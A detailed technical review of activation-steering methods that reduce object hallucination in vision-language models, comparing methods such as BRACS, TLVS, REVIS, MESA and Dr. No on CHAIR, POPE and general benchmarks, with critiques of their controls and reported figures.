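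| Split | Unsteered | Random vector | Average of all z | Predicted vector | z made with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Popular | 80.2% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The average vector and the predicted vectors come from the same training questions, so extra data cannot explain the gap of about four points between them. But the average is a very weak baseline here, because z points from "no" replies towards "yes" replies when the right answer is "yes", and the other way when it is "no". Over a balanced set of questions, these opposite directions mostly cancel out in the average.

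The network has to predict from the hidden state whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", because the answer largely determines the direction of z. It is therefore close to a classifier trained on the answers to 70% of the POPE benchmark. Its success is consistent with the evidence that models hold visual information they fail to use. To show that steering adds something, Parekh and colleagues would need to compare it with a classifier that takes the same hidden state as input and outputs "yes" or "no".

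The test questions may also overlap with the training questions. POPE's three splits share their "yes" questions, so the network saw some test questions during training unless the researchers kept all the questions about each photograph in either the training set or the test set. Their F1 scores do not help to detect a shift in the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, because almost all of them equal 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy. This formula results from counting every correct answer, including a correct "no", as a positive.

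Captions changed much less. One CHAIR score fell from 52.8% to 51.8% and the other from 17.3% to 16.1%. The column labels appear to be swapped, since the higher score is almost certainly CHAIRs. A one-point change in CHAIRs over 500 captions could easily be due to chance, though it is encouraging that recall rose from 71.2% to 73.5% at nearly the same caption length.

*SteerVLM* (2025) also uses training, but learns the intervention itself instead of predicting a vector made by subtraction. Its module has about 0.14% as many parameters as the model it steers, and is trained on pairs of prompts that describe a desired behaviour and its opposite. It adjusts each number in the hidden state separately and varies the adjustment between layers, so the user need not choose a layer. As more of these choices are learned, it becomes harder to tell how much of any gain comes from adapting to the input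 and how much from supervised training.

### Steering only when attention to the image is low

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use the model's own attention to decide when to steer. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector q and every earlier token has a key vector k. Their dot product gives a score, and a softmax converts the scores into shares of attention. The method, BRACS, averages the scores of all N image tokens over all H heads in a layer, before the softmax:

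s(x) = (1/HN) Σ_heads Σ_image tokens (q · k)/√d

Here x is the hidden state of the current token and d is the length of q and k.

In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, this average predicted hallucination. The researchers sorted about 3,000 object words into nine groups by s. In the lowest group, the model invented about 28% of the objects, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention. A word's position in the caption may explain part of this pattern, because attention to the image falls and hallucination rises as a caption gets longer.

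The correction comes from a short calculation. The query is a matrix times x, and the keys of the image tokens stay the same while the model writes. The score is therefore linear in x, and s(x) = g · x for some vector g. BRACS looks for the smallest change θ that brings the score up to a threshold τ, which the researchers call a barrier:

minimise |θ|² subject to g · (x + θ) ≥ τ

If s(x) is already at least τ, the answer is θ = 0. Otherwise, θ can have a part along g and a part at right angles to g. The second part makes θ longer without changing the score, so the smallest θ has the form cg. Setting the new score to exactly τ gives

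g · x + c|g|² = τ

c = (τ − s(x)) / |g|²

and one formula covers both cases:

θ = max(0, τ − s(x)) × g / |g|²

If τ = −5 and |g|² = 4, a token with a score of −6 receives a correction of 0.25g, which raises its score by 0.25 × 4 = 1. A token at −5.2 receives 0.05g, and a token at −4 receives nothing. BRACS adds αθ to the hidden state, with α = 1, before the layer computes its queries, keys and values. It needs no training and no second run of the model.

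The formula's guarantee is limited in two ways. LLaVA's language model rescales the hidden state before computing queries, so the calculation is exact only for the rescaled state. Also, a softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the image gets no larger share of attention if the correction raises the scores of text tokens as much as those of image tokens.

With greedy decoding, BRACS moderately reduced CHAIRs while removing few real objects from the captions. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 47.8% to 40.0% and recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. On Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIRs fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and recall rose from 75.6% to 77.4%.

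On yes-or-no questions, the same correction pushed LLaVA-1.5 towards "yes". Jana and colleagues report accuracy and F1 on POPE's adversarial split at several thresholds. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the other two columns follow from those scores:

| Threshold τ | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects (calculated) | "Yes" to absent objects (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.6% | 75% | 8% |
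| −6 | 83.2% | 75% | 8% |
| −5 (chosen) | 83.7% | 80% | 13% |
| −4 | 81.2% | 87% | 25% |
| −3 | 79.8% | 88% | 29% |

More attention to the image evidently does not necessarily improve visual grounding. At the chosen threshold, the model identified more of the objects that were present but also hallucinated more absent ones, and accuracy hardly changed. At −4, it answered yes for a quarter of the absent objects.

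Average accuracy over the three splits rose from 85.1% to 86.6%, but the underlying figures are inconsistent. They imply that the steered model answered "yes" for 87% of present objects on the random split, 86% on the popular split and 80% on the adversarial split. The splits share their "yes" questions, so with greedy decoding and the same settings, the percentage should be identical on all three, as it is for the unsteered model. Either the settings differed between splits or some of the scores are wrong.

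Evidence that BRACS benefits from steering selectively is limited. On 500 adversarial questions, it steered an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it monitors. The researchers compare it with an always-on version in only one caption, of a yellow bus, where constant steering added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light. Raising τ makes steering more frequent but also makes every correction larger, so the table above cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also found 28 questions that BRACS answered correctly but where at least one of four other methods changed a correct "yes" to a wrong "no". They do not count the opposite cases.

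*Vision-Language Introspection* (2026) also starts with a diagnosis. It looks for conflict between the model's language prior and the visual evidence, and locates the parts of the image on which the answer depends. It then steers the model towards those parts and away from the background, and reduces the model's confidence where the evidence does not support it. The method needs no training. Because the diagnosis affects both the steering direction and the confidence correction, each would need its own ablation.

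### Scaling the strength token by token

TLVS, the method in *Steer Where It Matters*, steers throughout the reply but varies the strength. Within each reply used to build the vectors, it subtracts the average hidden state of the 5% of tokens with the smallest absolute Δ from that of the 5% with the largest. The steering vector for each layer is the first principal component of these differences across many replies.

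The paper also estimates how much averaging over a whole reply weakens the vector. If only a share q of tokens carries the signal v and the rest add noise, the average is qv. Dividing by q restores the length but leaves a squared error about 1/q times that of an average over the right tokens alone, or 20 times for q = 0.05. More examples would reduce this noise, however. The paper cites two methods, VTI and VISTA, for whole-reply averaging, but neither averages over a reply in this way. Selecting tokens also introduces a confound. Words that depend on the image are mostly nouns and adjectives, while the others are mostly grammatical words, so the vector may partly represent that difference.

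A second step trains the vector on replies from the RLHF-V dataset, in which people corrected a model's hallucinations. The training makes the corrected replies more probable and penalises large changes to the model's predictions or to the original vector.

While the model writes, TLVS runs it with and without the image at every token, and measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are:

VS = Σ p_with(w) × log(p_with(w) / p_without(w))

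The sum runs over the words w in the vocabulary, and VS is zero if the image makes no difference. With the published constants, the strength is

λ = 1.5 × sigmoid((VS − 0.0913)/0.293 − 2.25)

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so λ stays between 0 and 1.5. The full method can also limit the steering strength at tokens where the model is already confident.

Suppose that, in the caption "A woman in a red coat sits on a bench", VS is 0.01 for the token "on", 0.75 for "bench" and 1.5 for "red". The formula gives strengths of 0.11, 0.75 and 1.39, which average 0.75, so a fixed strength of 0.75 would apply the same total strength across the three tokens. Suppose also that each unit of strength adds 1 to the right word's lead over its closest rival for "bench" and "red", which depend on the image, but as a side effect subtracts 1 from the lead of "on". If the lead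 is negative, the model writes the wrong word.

| Right word | VS | Lead without steering | Fixed strength | Lead | Adaptive strength | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| bench | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| red | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.39 | 0.39 |

Fixed steering is too weak to correct the coat's colour, but strong enough to make the model get "on" wrong. Adaptive steering gets all three words right with the same total strength.

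The example works because the word that needed correcting also had high visual sensitivity (VS). A hallucination from the language prior might have low sensitivity. If the model would write "dog" with or without the image, the two sets of predictions can be nearly identical, and a VS of 0.05 gives a strength of only 0.13. TLVS would then steer weakly on a word that needs correcting. On COCO captions, hallucinated objects received more strength on average than real ones, which suggests that this failure is not typical. But the labels came from captions written with steering, so they cover only the hallucinations that steering had caused or failed to prevent.

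TLVS lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 46.0% to 31.2% while recall rose from 78.9% to 82.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CHAIRs fell from 24.0% to 12.0%, but recall also fell, from 86.7% to 83.9%. Average POPE accuracy rose by 4.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 but by only 0.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. The comparisons between TLVS and older methods are less reliable because the CHAIR scores given for VTI, SHARP and Activation Steering Decoding match those in the original papers, which used different baselines.

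An ablation adds the components one at a time. Hal (replies with an invented object) and Cover (real objects named) are AMBER scores:

| Version | LLaVA-1.5: POPE | Hal | Cover | Qwen2.5-VL: POPE | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 85.1% | 36.4% | 50.3% | 86.9% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Original vector, fixed strength | 86.8% | 35.9% | 45.4% | 86.8% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Trained vector, fixed strength | 88.7% | 28.1% | 44.5% | 87.0% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
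| Trained vector, adaptive strength | 89.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

On LLaVA-1.5, training the vector lowered Hal by 7.8 points, and adaptive strength lowered it by another 8.4. On Qwen2.5-VL, the reductions were 6.8 and 3.3 points, respectively. A large part of the improvement therefore comes from human-corrected data, which VTI and VISTA did not use. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on the same dataset lowered Hal to 27.3%, close to the result for the trained vector at fixed strength.

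Cover scores are the best evidence for adaptive strength. Fixed steering made LLaVA-1.5 leave out more real objects, whereas the adaptive version named slightly more of them than the unsteered model and still hallucinated less. A general tendency towards shorter or more cautious replies would not produce both results. The ablation does not include adaptive strength with the untrained vector, so it cannot show whether adaptive strength works without the corrected data.

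### Changing the prompt's stored state before writing begins

In *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer the model once, during the prefill, before it writes anything. In this stage, every layer stores a key and a value for each token of the prompt. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model uses this store, the KV cache, to generate every later word, so a single edit to it can influence the whole reply.

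They argue that steering should act early because one hallucination can lead to others later in the reply. They report that VISTA reduces hallucination but increases the share of the remaining hallucinations that follow from an earlier one. That share can rise even when the number of such errors falls, so the increase alone does not show that steering causes more of them.

To make the image vectors, they used COCO's outlines of objects to produce two versions of each photograph, one with only the object and the other with only the background. They subtracted the keys and values of the second from those of the first and averaged the result over the image tokens and then over 100 examples. The text vectors compare the words for objects in a caption with the remaining words. The edit at each layer is

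K' = K + λ_K S_K

V' = V + λ_V S_V

where S_K and S_V are the vectors for keys and values. The image vectors go to every image token and the text vectors to the last token of the prompt. Neither the vectors nor the strengths depend on the input, so this is static steering at a different stage.

Whether steering starts during the prefill or only during decoding matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model generates its first word from the hidden state of the last prompt token, at the end of the prefill, and on POPE that word is usually the answer. Steering that starts during decoding is then too late to change the "yes" or "no" and can affect only the explanation that follows. In a caption, it can still influence the many words after the first.

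Papers do not always make this timing clear. Zhang and colleagues describe a normal prefill followed by an edit to the cache. If the model took its first word from that normal pass, the edit would come too late to change a yes-or-no answer. The formula in *Learning to Steer* raises the same problem because it covers only the tokens after the prompt. Both methods changed POPE scores, so their code presumably applies the edit before the model chooses its first word, for instance by processing the last prompt token again. Anyone reproducing these methods needs to check when the edit is applied.

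With greedy decoding, Prefill-Time Intervention lowered CHAIRs from 47.4% to 15.4% on LLaVA-1.5, from 39.6% to 20.6% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 25.8% to 19.2% on DeepSeek-VL-Chat. In the same experiments, VISTA reached 20.4%, 39.0% and 22.2%, respectively. But Prefill-Time Intervention also lowered the F1 for objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions from 75.3% to 72.7%. If precision here is 1 − CHAIRi, recall fell from about 67% to 59%, so some of the reduction in hallucination came from naming fewer objects.

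With answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities, LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.9% to 82.2%. The published scores imply that it said "yes" to about 22% of absent objects, down from 27%, while its rate of "yes" answers for present objects fell by only about one percentage point. This is better than a uniform push towards "no". The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.3 points.

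The ablation varies which tokens receive the edit. The image vectors alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs to 16.8% when applied to all image tokens, but only to 41.2% when applied to the last token. The text vectors lowered it to 40.8% when applied to the last token. This fits Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' finding that the image's content is mainly in the image tokens. The ablation does not isolate the effect of timing, which would require applying the same vectors to the same tokens before the model writes in one run and while it writes in another. VTI and VISTA differ from this method in their vectors and where they apply them, as well as in timing.

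### Whether adapting to the input produces the gain

The methods differ greatly in cost and in how closely their fixed-steering controls match the adaptive version:

| Method | What depends on the input | Added time | Closest control | Result against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering | Vector | Small | One vector from all clusters | Better on all four kinds of MME question |
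| Learn-to-Steer | Vector | Very small | Average vector from the same data | 4.2 points higher on POPE |
| BRACS | Timing and strength | About 25% per token | Always-on steering | One example caption |
| TLVS | Strength | 105% per token | Same vector, fixed strength | On LLaVA-1.5, 1.1 points higher on POPE and 8.4 lower on Hal |
| Prefill-Time Intervention | Nothing | At most 2% per token | None for timing | Unknown |

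TLVS has the strongest evidence, since its last two versions, one fixed and one adaptive, share the same vector and training data. But the fixed version may have used too high a strength. Under the published constants, the adaptive version gives a token of average sensitivity a strength of only 0.14. If the fixed version steered most tokens much more strongly than that, weaker steering overall could explain why the adaptive version named more real objects.

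A simple control would settle whether the gain comes from the timing of the steering or only from its amount. The experimenter would record the strengths that TLVS assigns in each reply, shuffle them among the tokens and steer again. The total steering would stay the same, so if the shuffled version did as well, timing would not explain the gain. BRACS could be tested similarly, with corrections of the same size at randomly chosen tokens and layers. For retrieval, the experimenter could give each question the vector of a wrong cluster.

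The fixed version's layer and strength should also be tuned separately, on images outside the test set. Jana and colleagues chose their settings on POPE's adversarial questions and then reported results on those same questions. An adaptive method usually has more settings to tune than a fixed one, so it benefits more from tuning on the test questions. Until studies include these controls, the main evidence for adaptive strength is TLVS's results on AMBER, and the evidence for choosing a new vector for each input is weaker.

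## What steering costs in detail, fluency and other abilities

A vector meant to strengthen visual grounding can also encode other properties, such as a preference for short captions, more caution or a stronger language prior. Researchers call this entanglement. Steering adds α times the whole vector, so raising α to remove more hallucinations strengthens the unwanted effects too.

### Earlier endings and rarer words

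Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, write a steering vector as the sum of two parts:

v = v_hallucination + v_other

The second part changes how the model writes. Nobody can observe the two parts separately, so the researchers varied the strength of two older methods and looked for signs of the second part in LLaVA-1.5's captions. VTI takes its vectors from masked images and false captions, while Nullu removes directions linked to hallucination. As VTI's strength rose, hallucination fell but the captions got shorter. Nullu's captions stayed the same length or grew slightly.

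To find out why VTI shortens captions, the researchers made the steered and unsteered models process the same text and compared their scores for the next token. A model ends its reply by choosing a special end marker, and the margin against ending is

margin = (highest logit of any other token) − (logit of the end marker)

If the best word has a logit of 6 and the end marker has 4, the margin is 2 and the model keeps writing. If steering lowers the word's logit to 4.5 and raises the end marker's to 5, the margin is −0.5 and the caption ends there. VTI lowered the margin throughout the text. Both models had processed the same words, so a difference in what they had already written cannot explain the lower margin.

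Nullu changed the choice of words in captions, using rare words more often and common ones less. This is a change of style rather than an error, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that more specific words increase the risk of hallucination.

### Removing the language prior from the vector

Wu and colleagues, in their work on REVIS, identify the language prior as the unwanted part. They averaged two differences over 100 examples, using the hidden state at the end of each text:

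v = average of [h(image, true caption) − h(no image, true caption)]

p = average of [h(no image, false caption) − h(no image, refusal)]

The first is the raw visual vector. The second represents guessing without an image, as opposed to a refusal such as "I don't see any image here."

Wu and colleagues found that v reduced hallucination more than VTI did at steering strengths below 0.4. Above 0.5 the results worsened quickly, and at about 0.7 the model collapsed into repetition and empty replies. They attribute this to the overlap between v and p in the deep layers, but don't quantify it. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built similar vectors for LLaVA-1.5, but took p from the difference between wrong and right answers with the image masked. The cosine similarity between their v and p was 0.40.

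Orthogonal projection removes the overlap. If p has length 1, the corrected vector is

v⊥ = v − (v · p)p

If p = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1), then v · p = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so each unit of steering strength α moves the hidden state two units along the prior direction p. Subtracting 2p = (1.2, 1.6) from v leaves v⊥ = (0.8, −0.6). Since v⊥ · p = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, steering along v⊥ does not move the state along p for any α.

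The correction is much smaller at the overlap that Alvi and colleagues measured. If v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.40 with p, the projection leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.92, which still has a cosine of 0.92 with the original. They report that the correction still improved CHAIR with everything else unchanged. In REVIS, the projection may remove more than guessing, because its p comes from comparing a full caption with a one-line refusal. That p probably also represents length and willingness to describe.

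Projection alone did not prevent collapse. REVIS steers at a single layer, and only at tokens whose hidden state points away from the projected vector, v⊥, by more than a set threshold. When steered with v⊥ but without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 broke down and filled one caption with the word "until". LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIRs rose from 30% without steering to 34%, while Qwen2.5-VL hardly changed.

The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. Moving the edit from LLaVA-1.5's second-to-last layer to its last raised CHAIRi from 14.2% to 47.8%. Alvi and colleagues' own version also did worse after the same move, with F1 on yes-or-no questions falling from 88.6% to 72.4%.

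With the full method, the two CHAIR scores moved very differently:

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% |

On LLaVA-1.5, far fewer captions contained an invented object, but the share of object mentions that were false fell only slightly. This could be because the model named fewer objects and was wrong about them nearly as often, or because its errors were concentrated in fewer captions. Recall and caption length would help to show which, but Wu and colleagues report neither. The scores come from only 100 photographs, so the change on Qwen2.5-VL amounts to six captions.

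On POPE, REVIS's corrected vector still made the models answer "yes" more often. In the adversarial split, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 86.4% of the objects that were present, up from 79.9%. Its accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 87.8%, which implies that it wrongly answered "yes" to about 11% of the questions about absent objects, up from about 6%.

Two vectors can be at right angles and still represent related things. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) makes this point about its own decomposition, in which training, rather than the right angle, gives each part its role. *Vision-Language Introspection* tries to avoid the language prior from the start. It keeps the text the same and subtracts the hidden state for an image with the object masked from the state for an image with the background masked, so the language component cancels. This does not guarantee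 that the difference is orthogonal to the language component, although the paper infers that it is. If the language component is (0, 3) and the two images add (2, 1) and (1, 0), the difference is (1, 1), which still points partly along the language component. The raw vector in REVIS also came from pairs with identical text, and it still overlapped with the prior.

### Training a cleaner contrast

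Zhang and colleagues' own method, MESA, changes the examples used to compute the steering vector instead of correcting the vector afterwards. They argue that noise or masks disturb the model in many ways at once. MESA trains a small network to alter the visual tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it makes when the image is noisy, masked, blurred, scrambled or missing. A second training term keeps the probabilities of all but the few most likely tokens close to their original values. The steering vector is the first principal component of the differences between the original and altered hidden states.

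The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 COCO photographs with greedy decoding:

| Model | Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unsteered | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL | Unsteered | 38.7% | 14.3% | 72.7% | 82.4 |
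| Qwen-VL | VTI | 31.4% | 9.3% | 72.3% | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Nullu | 34.2% | 10.3% | 71.8% | 81.0 |
| Qwen-VL | MESA | 29.0% | 8.2% | 72.7% | 83.7 |

MESA recovered most of the response length lost with VTI, and kept the model's margin against ending a response and its word frequencies close to their unsteered values. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 named 50.9% of the annotated objects without steering, 47.6% with VTI and 50.4% with MESA. Zhang and colleagues use these measurements to answer the objection that steering only makes models terse.

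MESA preserves detail less convincingly when the model samples its words. Under five sampling methods, it made LLaVA-1.5's captions about a tenth shorter and lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Recall also dropped sharply when the steering strength rose from 1.4, the chosen value, to 1.6.

An ablation raises doubts about why MESA works. Training with only the term that preserves the original predictions lowered CHAIRs to 41.6%, while training with only the term that imitates degraded images lowered it to 46.4%. The first version reduced hallucination more even though it had no hallucination target. Using both terms worked far better than using either alone, but the resulting vector may not represent hallucination specifically.

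### Saying less or seeing better

Caption length does not reliably show whether a model identifies image content more accurately or only mentions fewer things. Lee (2026) showed this in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* with four fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original model (93 words against 90) but named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2.

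Lee therefore compared models at equal recall. Adding a constant to the logit of the end marker makes the original model stop earlier, and a larger constant lowers its recall further. The share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

s = (H_original − H_stopped) / (H_original − H_tuned)

Here H is CHAIRi, and H_stopped is the original model's CHAIRi when it is stopped early enough to match the fine-tuned model's recall. RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, but recall also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. At that lower recall, the original model's CHAIRi was about 7.7%. So s is 6.7/11.0, or 61%, and early stopping cannot explain the remaining 4.3 points of improvement. For three of the four models, s was between 58% and 86% across two sets of photographs.

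These models were fine-tuned rather than steered, but the stopping curve comes from the original LLaVA-1.5, so it gives a rough comparison for steering. Going by Lee's figures, early stopping lowers CHAIRi by 0.5 to 0.9 points for each point of recall lost. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall by 2.6 points and its CHAIRi by 1.4. For the same loss of recall, early stopping would have lowered CHAIRi by 1.3 to 2.3 points. MESA lowered recall by 1.9 points and CHAIRi by 4.8, where early stopping would have lowered CHAIRi by 1.0 to 1.7. By this estimate, VTI did no better than early stopping, while most of MESA's improvement exceeds what early stopping would achieve. The photographs and baselines differ between the two sets of results, so only the large gap for MESA means much.

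VTI looks better on Qwen-VL, where it lowered CHAIRi by 5.0 points while recall fell by only 0.4 points, even though the captions were 15% shorter. Shorter captions can therefore leave out mostly errors and repetition. This fits the original VTI experiments, where recall rose slightly.

Making a terse model write more may not restore the objects missing from its captions. When Lee made three of the fine-tuned models less likely to stop, this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

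In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) also test whether shorter captions explain the drop in hallucination. They fine-tune selected attention heads instead of steering, and penalise object words when those heads attend too little to the image. This cut the average caption from 61 words to 30 and lowered recall from 78% to 70%. When both models had the same maximum length, CHAIRs still fell from 28.0% to 21.5% with a limit of 64 tokens, and from 51.3% to 21.5% with a limit of 128. They conclude that truncation alone does not explain the reduction.

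But the same token limit does not produce captions of equal length. At 128 tokens, the original model wrote 84 words and the modified one 44. The lengths are closer when the original model is limited to 64 tokens, where it wrote 50 words, and the modified model stays at 128. The gap in CHAIRs then falls from 30 points to 6.5. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the model more conservative and that a fully length-matched test is still missing.

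### Refusing to answer

A model should sometimes decline to answer, for example when a user asks what colour the dog's collar is in a photograph without a dog. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer LLaVA-1.6 towards declining, which makes the drawbacks of caution easy to measure.

Dr. No uses a purpose-built set of 25,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the option "Unanswerable". Some are unanswerable because the image is the wrong one, the object asked about is absent or the right answer is missing from the options. A sparse autoencoder provides features that are more active when the model correctly declines to answer, and others that are more active when it correctly answers. During the prefill only, Dr. No adds the directions of the top three features of the first kind and subtracts those of the second. It steers more strongly when the features linked to declining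 are already active.

The table shows accuracy on UNK-VQA, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| Setting | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Dr. No, α = 1 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 36.9% |
| Dr. No, α = 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
| Dr. No, α = 5 (chosen) | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
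| Dr. No, α = 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2% |
| Constant of 2 added to the logit for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |

At the chosen strength, the model gained 17 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6 on answerable ones. Steering with random features raised the harmonic mean only to 35.6%, so the choice of features matters. But the simple constant performed almost exactly like steering at α = 7. In their main comparison, Hasanov and colleagues set the constant to 1, which scored 36.3% and makes the advantage of steering look larger. Much of Dr. No's effect on this test resembles a general tendency to decline to answer.

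MM-UPD is a stricter test because it pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. Paired accuracy rose from 37.2% to 45.5% when none of the options fitted the question, and from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question did not fit the image. Accuracy on the answerable versions fell by only about one point. When the right answer was missing from the list, paired accuracy rose from 24.6% to 30.2%, but adding a constant did better, at 37.5%.

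### Scores on general benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested VTI and REVIS on broader abilities. Besides MME, they used MM-Vet, in which a language model grades open-ended answers, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice benchmark MMMU.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | VTI | REVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MME | 1,754 | 1,507 | 1,787 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MM-Vet | 35.9 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
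| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | MME | 1,804 | 1,685 | 1,817 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | MM-Vet | 47.0 | 43.4 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | MMMU-Pro | 24.8% | – | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MME | 2,328 | 2,084 | 2,345 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MM-Vet | 70.2 | 56.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMMU-Pro | 34.8% | – | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | MM-Vet | 74.3 | – | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | MMMU-Pro | 42.2% | – | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MMMU-Pro | 38.0% | – | 39.2% |

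VTI clearly damaged other abilities. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the MM-Vet score for generating text from 59.0 to 37.8 and the score for knowledge from 58.6 to 39.9, while the maths score rose slightly. Early stopping could account for part of this, since it hurts long answers most. It cannot easily explain the fall on MME, where the model answers yes or no. VTI's developers did not test it on LLaVA-NeXT or Qwen2.5-VL, so a lower steering strength might have done less harm to those two models. But LLaVA-1.5, which they did test, also scored lower on both MM-Vet and MME.

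REVIS did little or no damage. The only visible loss was on LLaVA-1.5, where MM-Vet fell by 2.4 points. Wu and colleagues call that score stable, but its component for recognising what is in the image fell from 41.9 to 36.1, while its spatial component rose from 26.9 to 34.7. The small gains elsewhere are not evidence of better reasoning. On Qwen2.5-VL, MM-Vet varied between 69.5 and 73.1 as the steering strength changed, and the gain on MMMU-Pro appears to come from about five answers in 600. Alvi and colleagues, whose method lowers the threshold for steering when the model is uncertain, also found MME and MM-Vet effectively unchanged.

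The effect of MESA and Dr. No on general ability is untested, since neither paper includes MME, MMBench or MMMU. Fluency has had even less attention. Zhang and colleagues compare word frequencies and have GPT-4o grade captions for accuracy and detail, and Wu and colleagues print examples of collapse. Neither group asks people to judge how well the steered text reads.

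## Whether one vector works on new images and new visual tasks

Most of the gains described so far come from tests on the kinds of images and questions that the researchers used to make or tune their vectors. Users will have other images and questions. The table lists four possible changes, from easiest to hardest.

| Change | Example | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | A street instead of a park | Vector transfer |
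| New image domain | Chest X-rays from another hospital | The direction carries over, with a new strength or layer |
| New answer format | "Is there a dog?" instead of "Describe this image" | Vector transfer in some tests, no gain in others |
| New visual skill | Judging depth instead of naming objects | A few cases of vector transfer, otherwise method transfer |

Many papers keep the direction but choose a new strength or layer for each test. SAVE, for instance, steers LLaVA-1.6 along the same feature for captions and POPE, but at different strengths. This is stronger evidence than method transfer because the direction is reused, but weaker than vector transfer because choosing the strength still requires labelled examples from the new setting.

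### New images from the same collection

Static methods usually work on new images. VTI computes its vectors from at most 80 example images, and they reduce hallucination in captions of hundreds of other COCO photographs.

*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* learns a vector from just one photograph. In its method, OSGA, the model writes several captions for each candidate photograph, and a program picks the photograph whose CHAIR scores vary most. The model describes such a photograph correctly in some captions and incorrectly in others, so the method can take a good caption and a bad one from them. The chosen photograph shows giraffes on a hillside, and the bad caption adds an ostrich. The paper calls the process self-supervised because the model writes both captions, but CHAIR needs object labels for the candidate photographs.

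OSGA starts from a random vector v, adds it to the hidden states of all the image tokens at one layer, and adjusts v to minimise

−Σ log p(token of good caption) − Σ log(1 − p(token of bad caption)) + penalty

The first two terms make the good caption more likely and the bad one less likely. The second term also discourages correct words in the bad caption, such as "giraffe". The penalty keeps v close to an "anchor". To compute the anchor, OSGA uses a text-to-image model to draw a picture from the vision-language model's own caption, then subtracts the features of that picture from those of the photograph. An invented ostrich would appear only in the drawn picture, so the anchor points away from the ostrich's features.

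The paper tested several versions on LLaVA-1.5 with 500 other COCO photographs:

| Vector | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| A new vector for each image | 47.8% | 12.7% | 80.1% |
| One random image's vector, used for all | 51.4% ± 3.1 | 13.5% ± 1.9 | 80.1% ± 1.1 |
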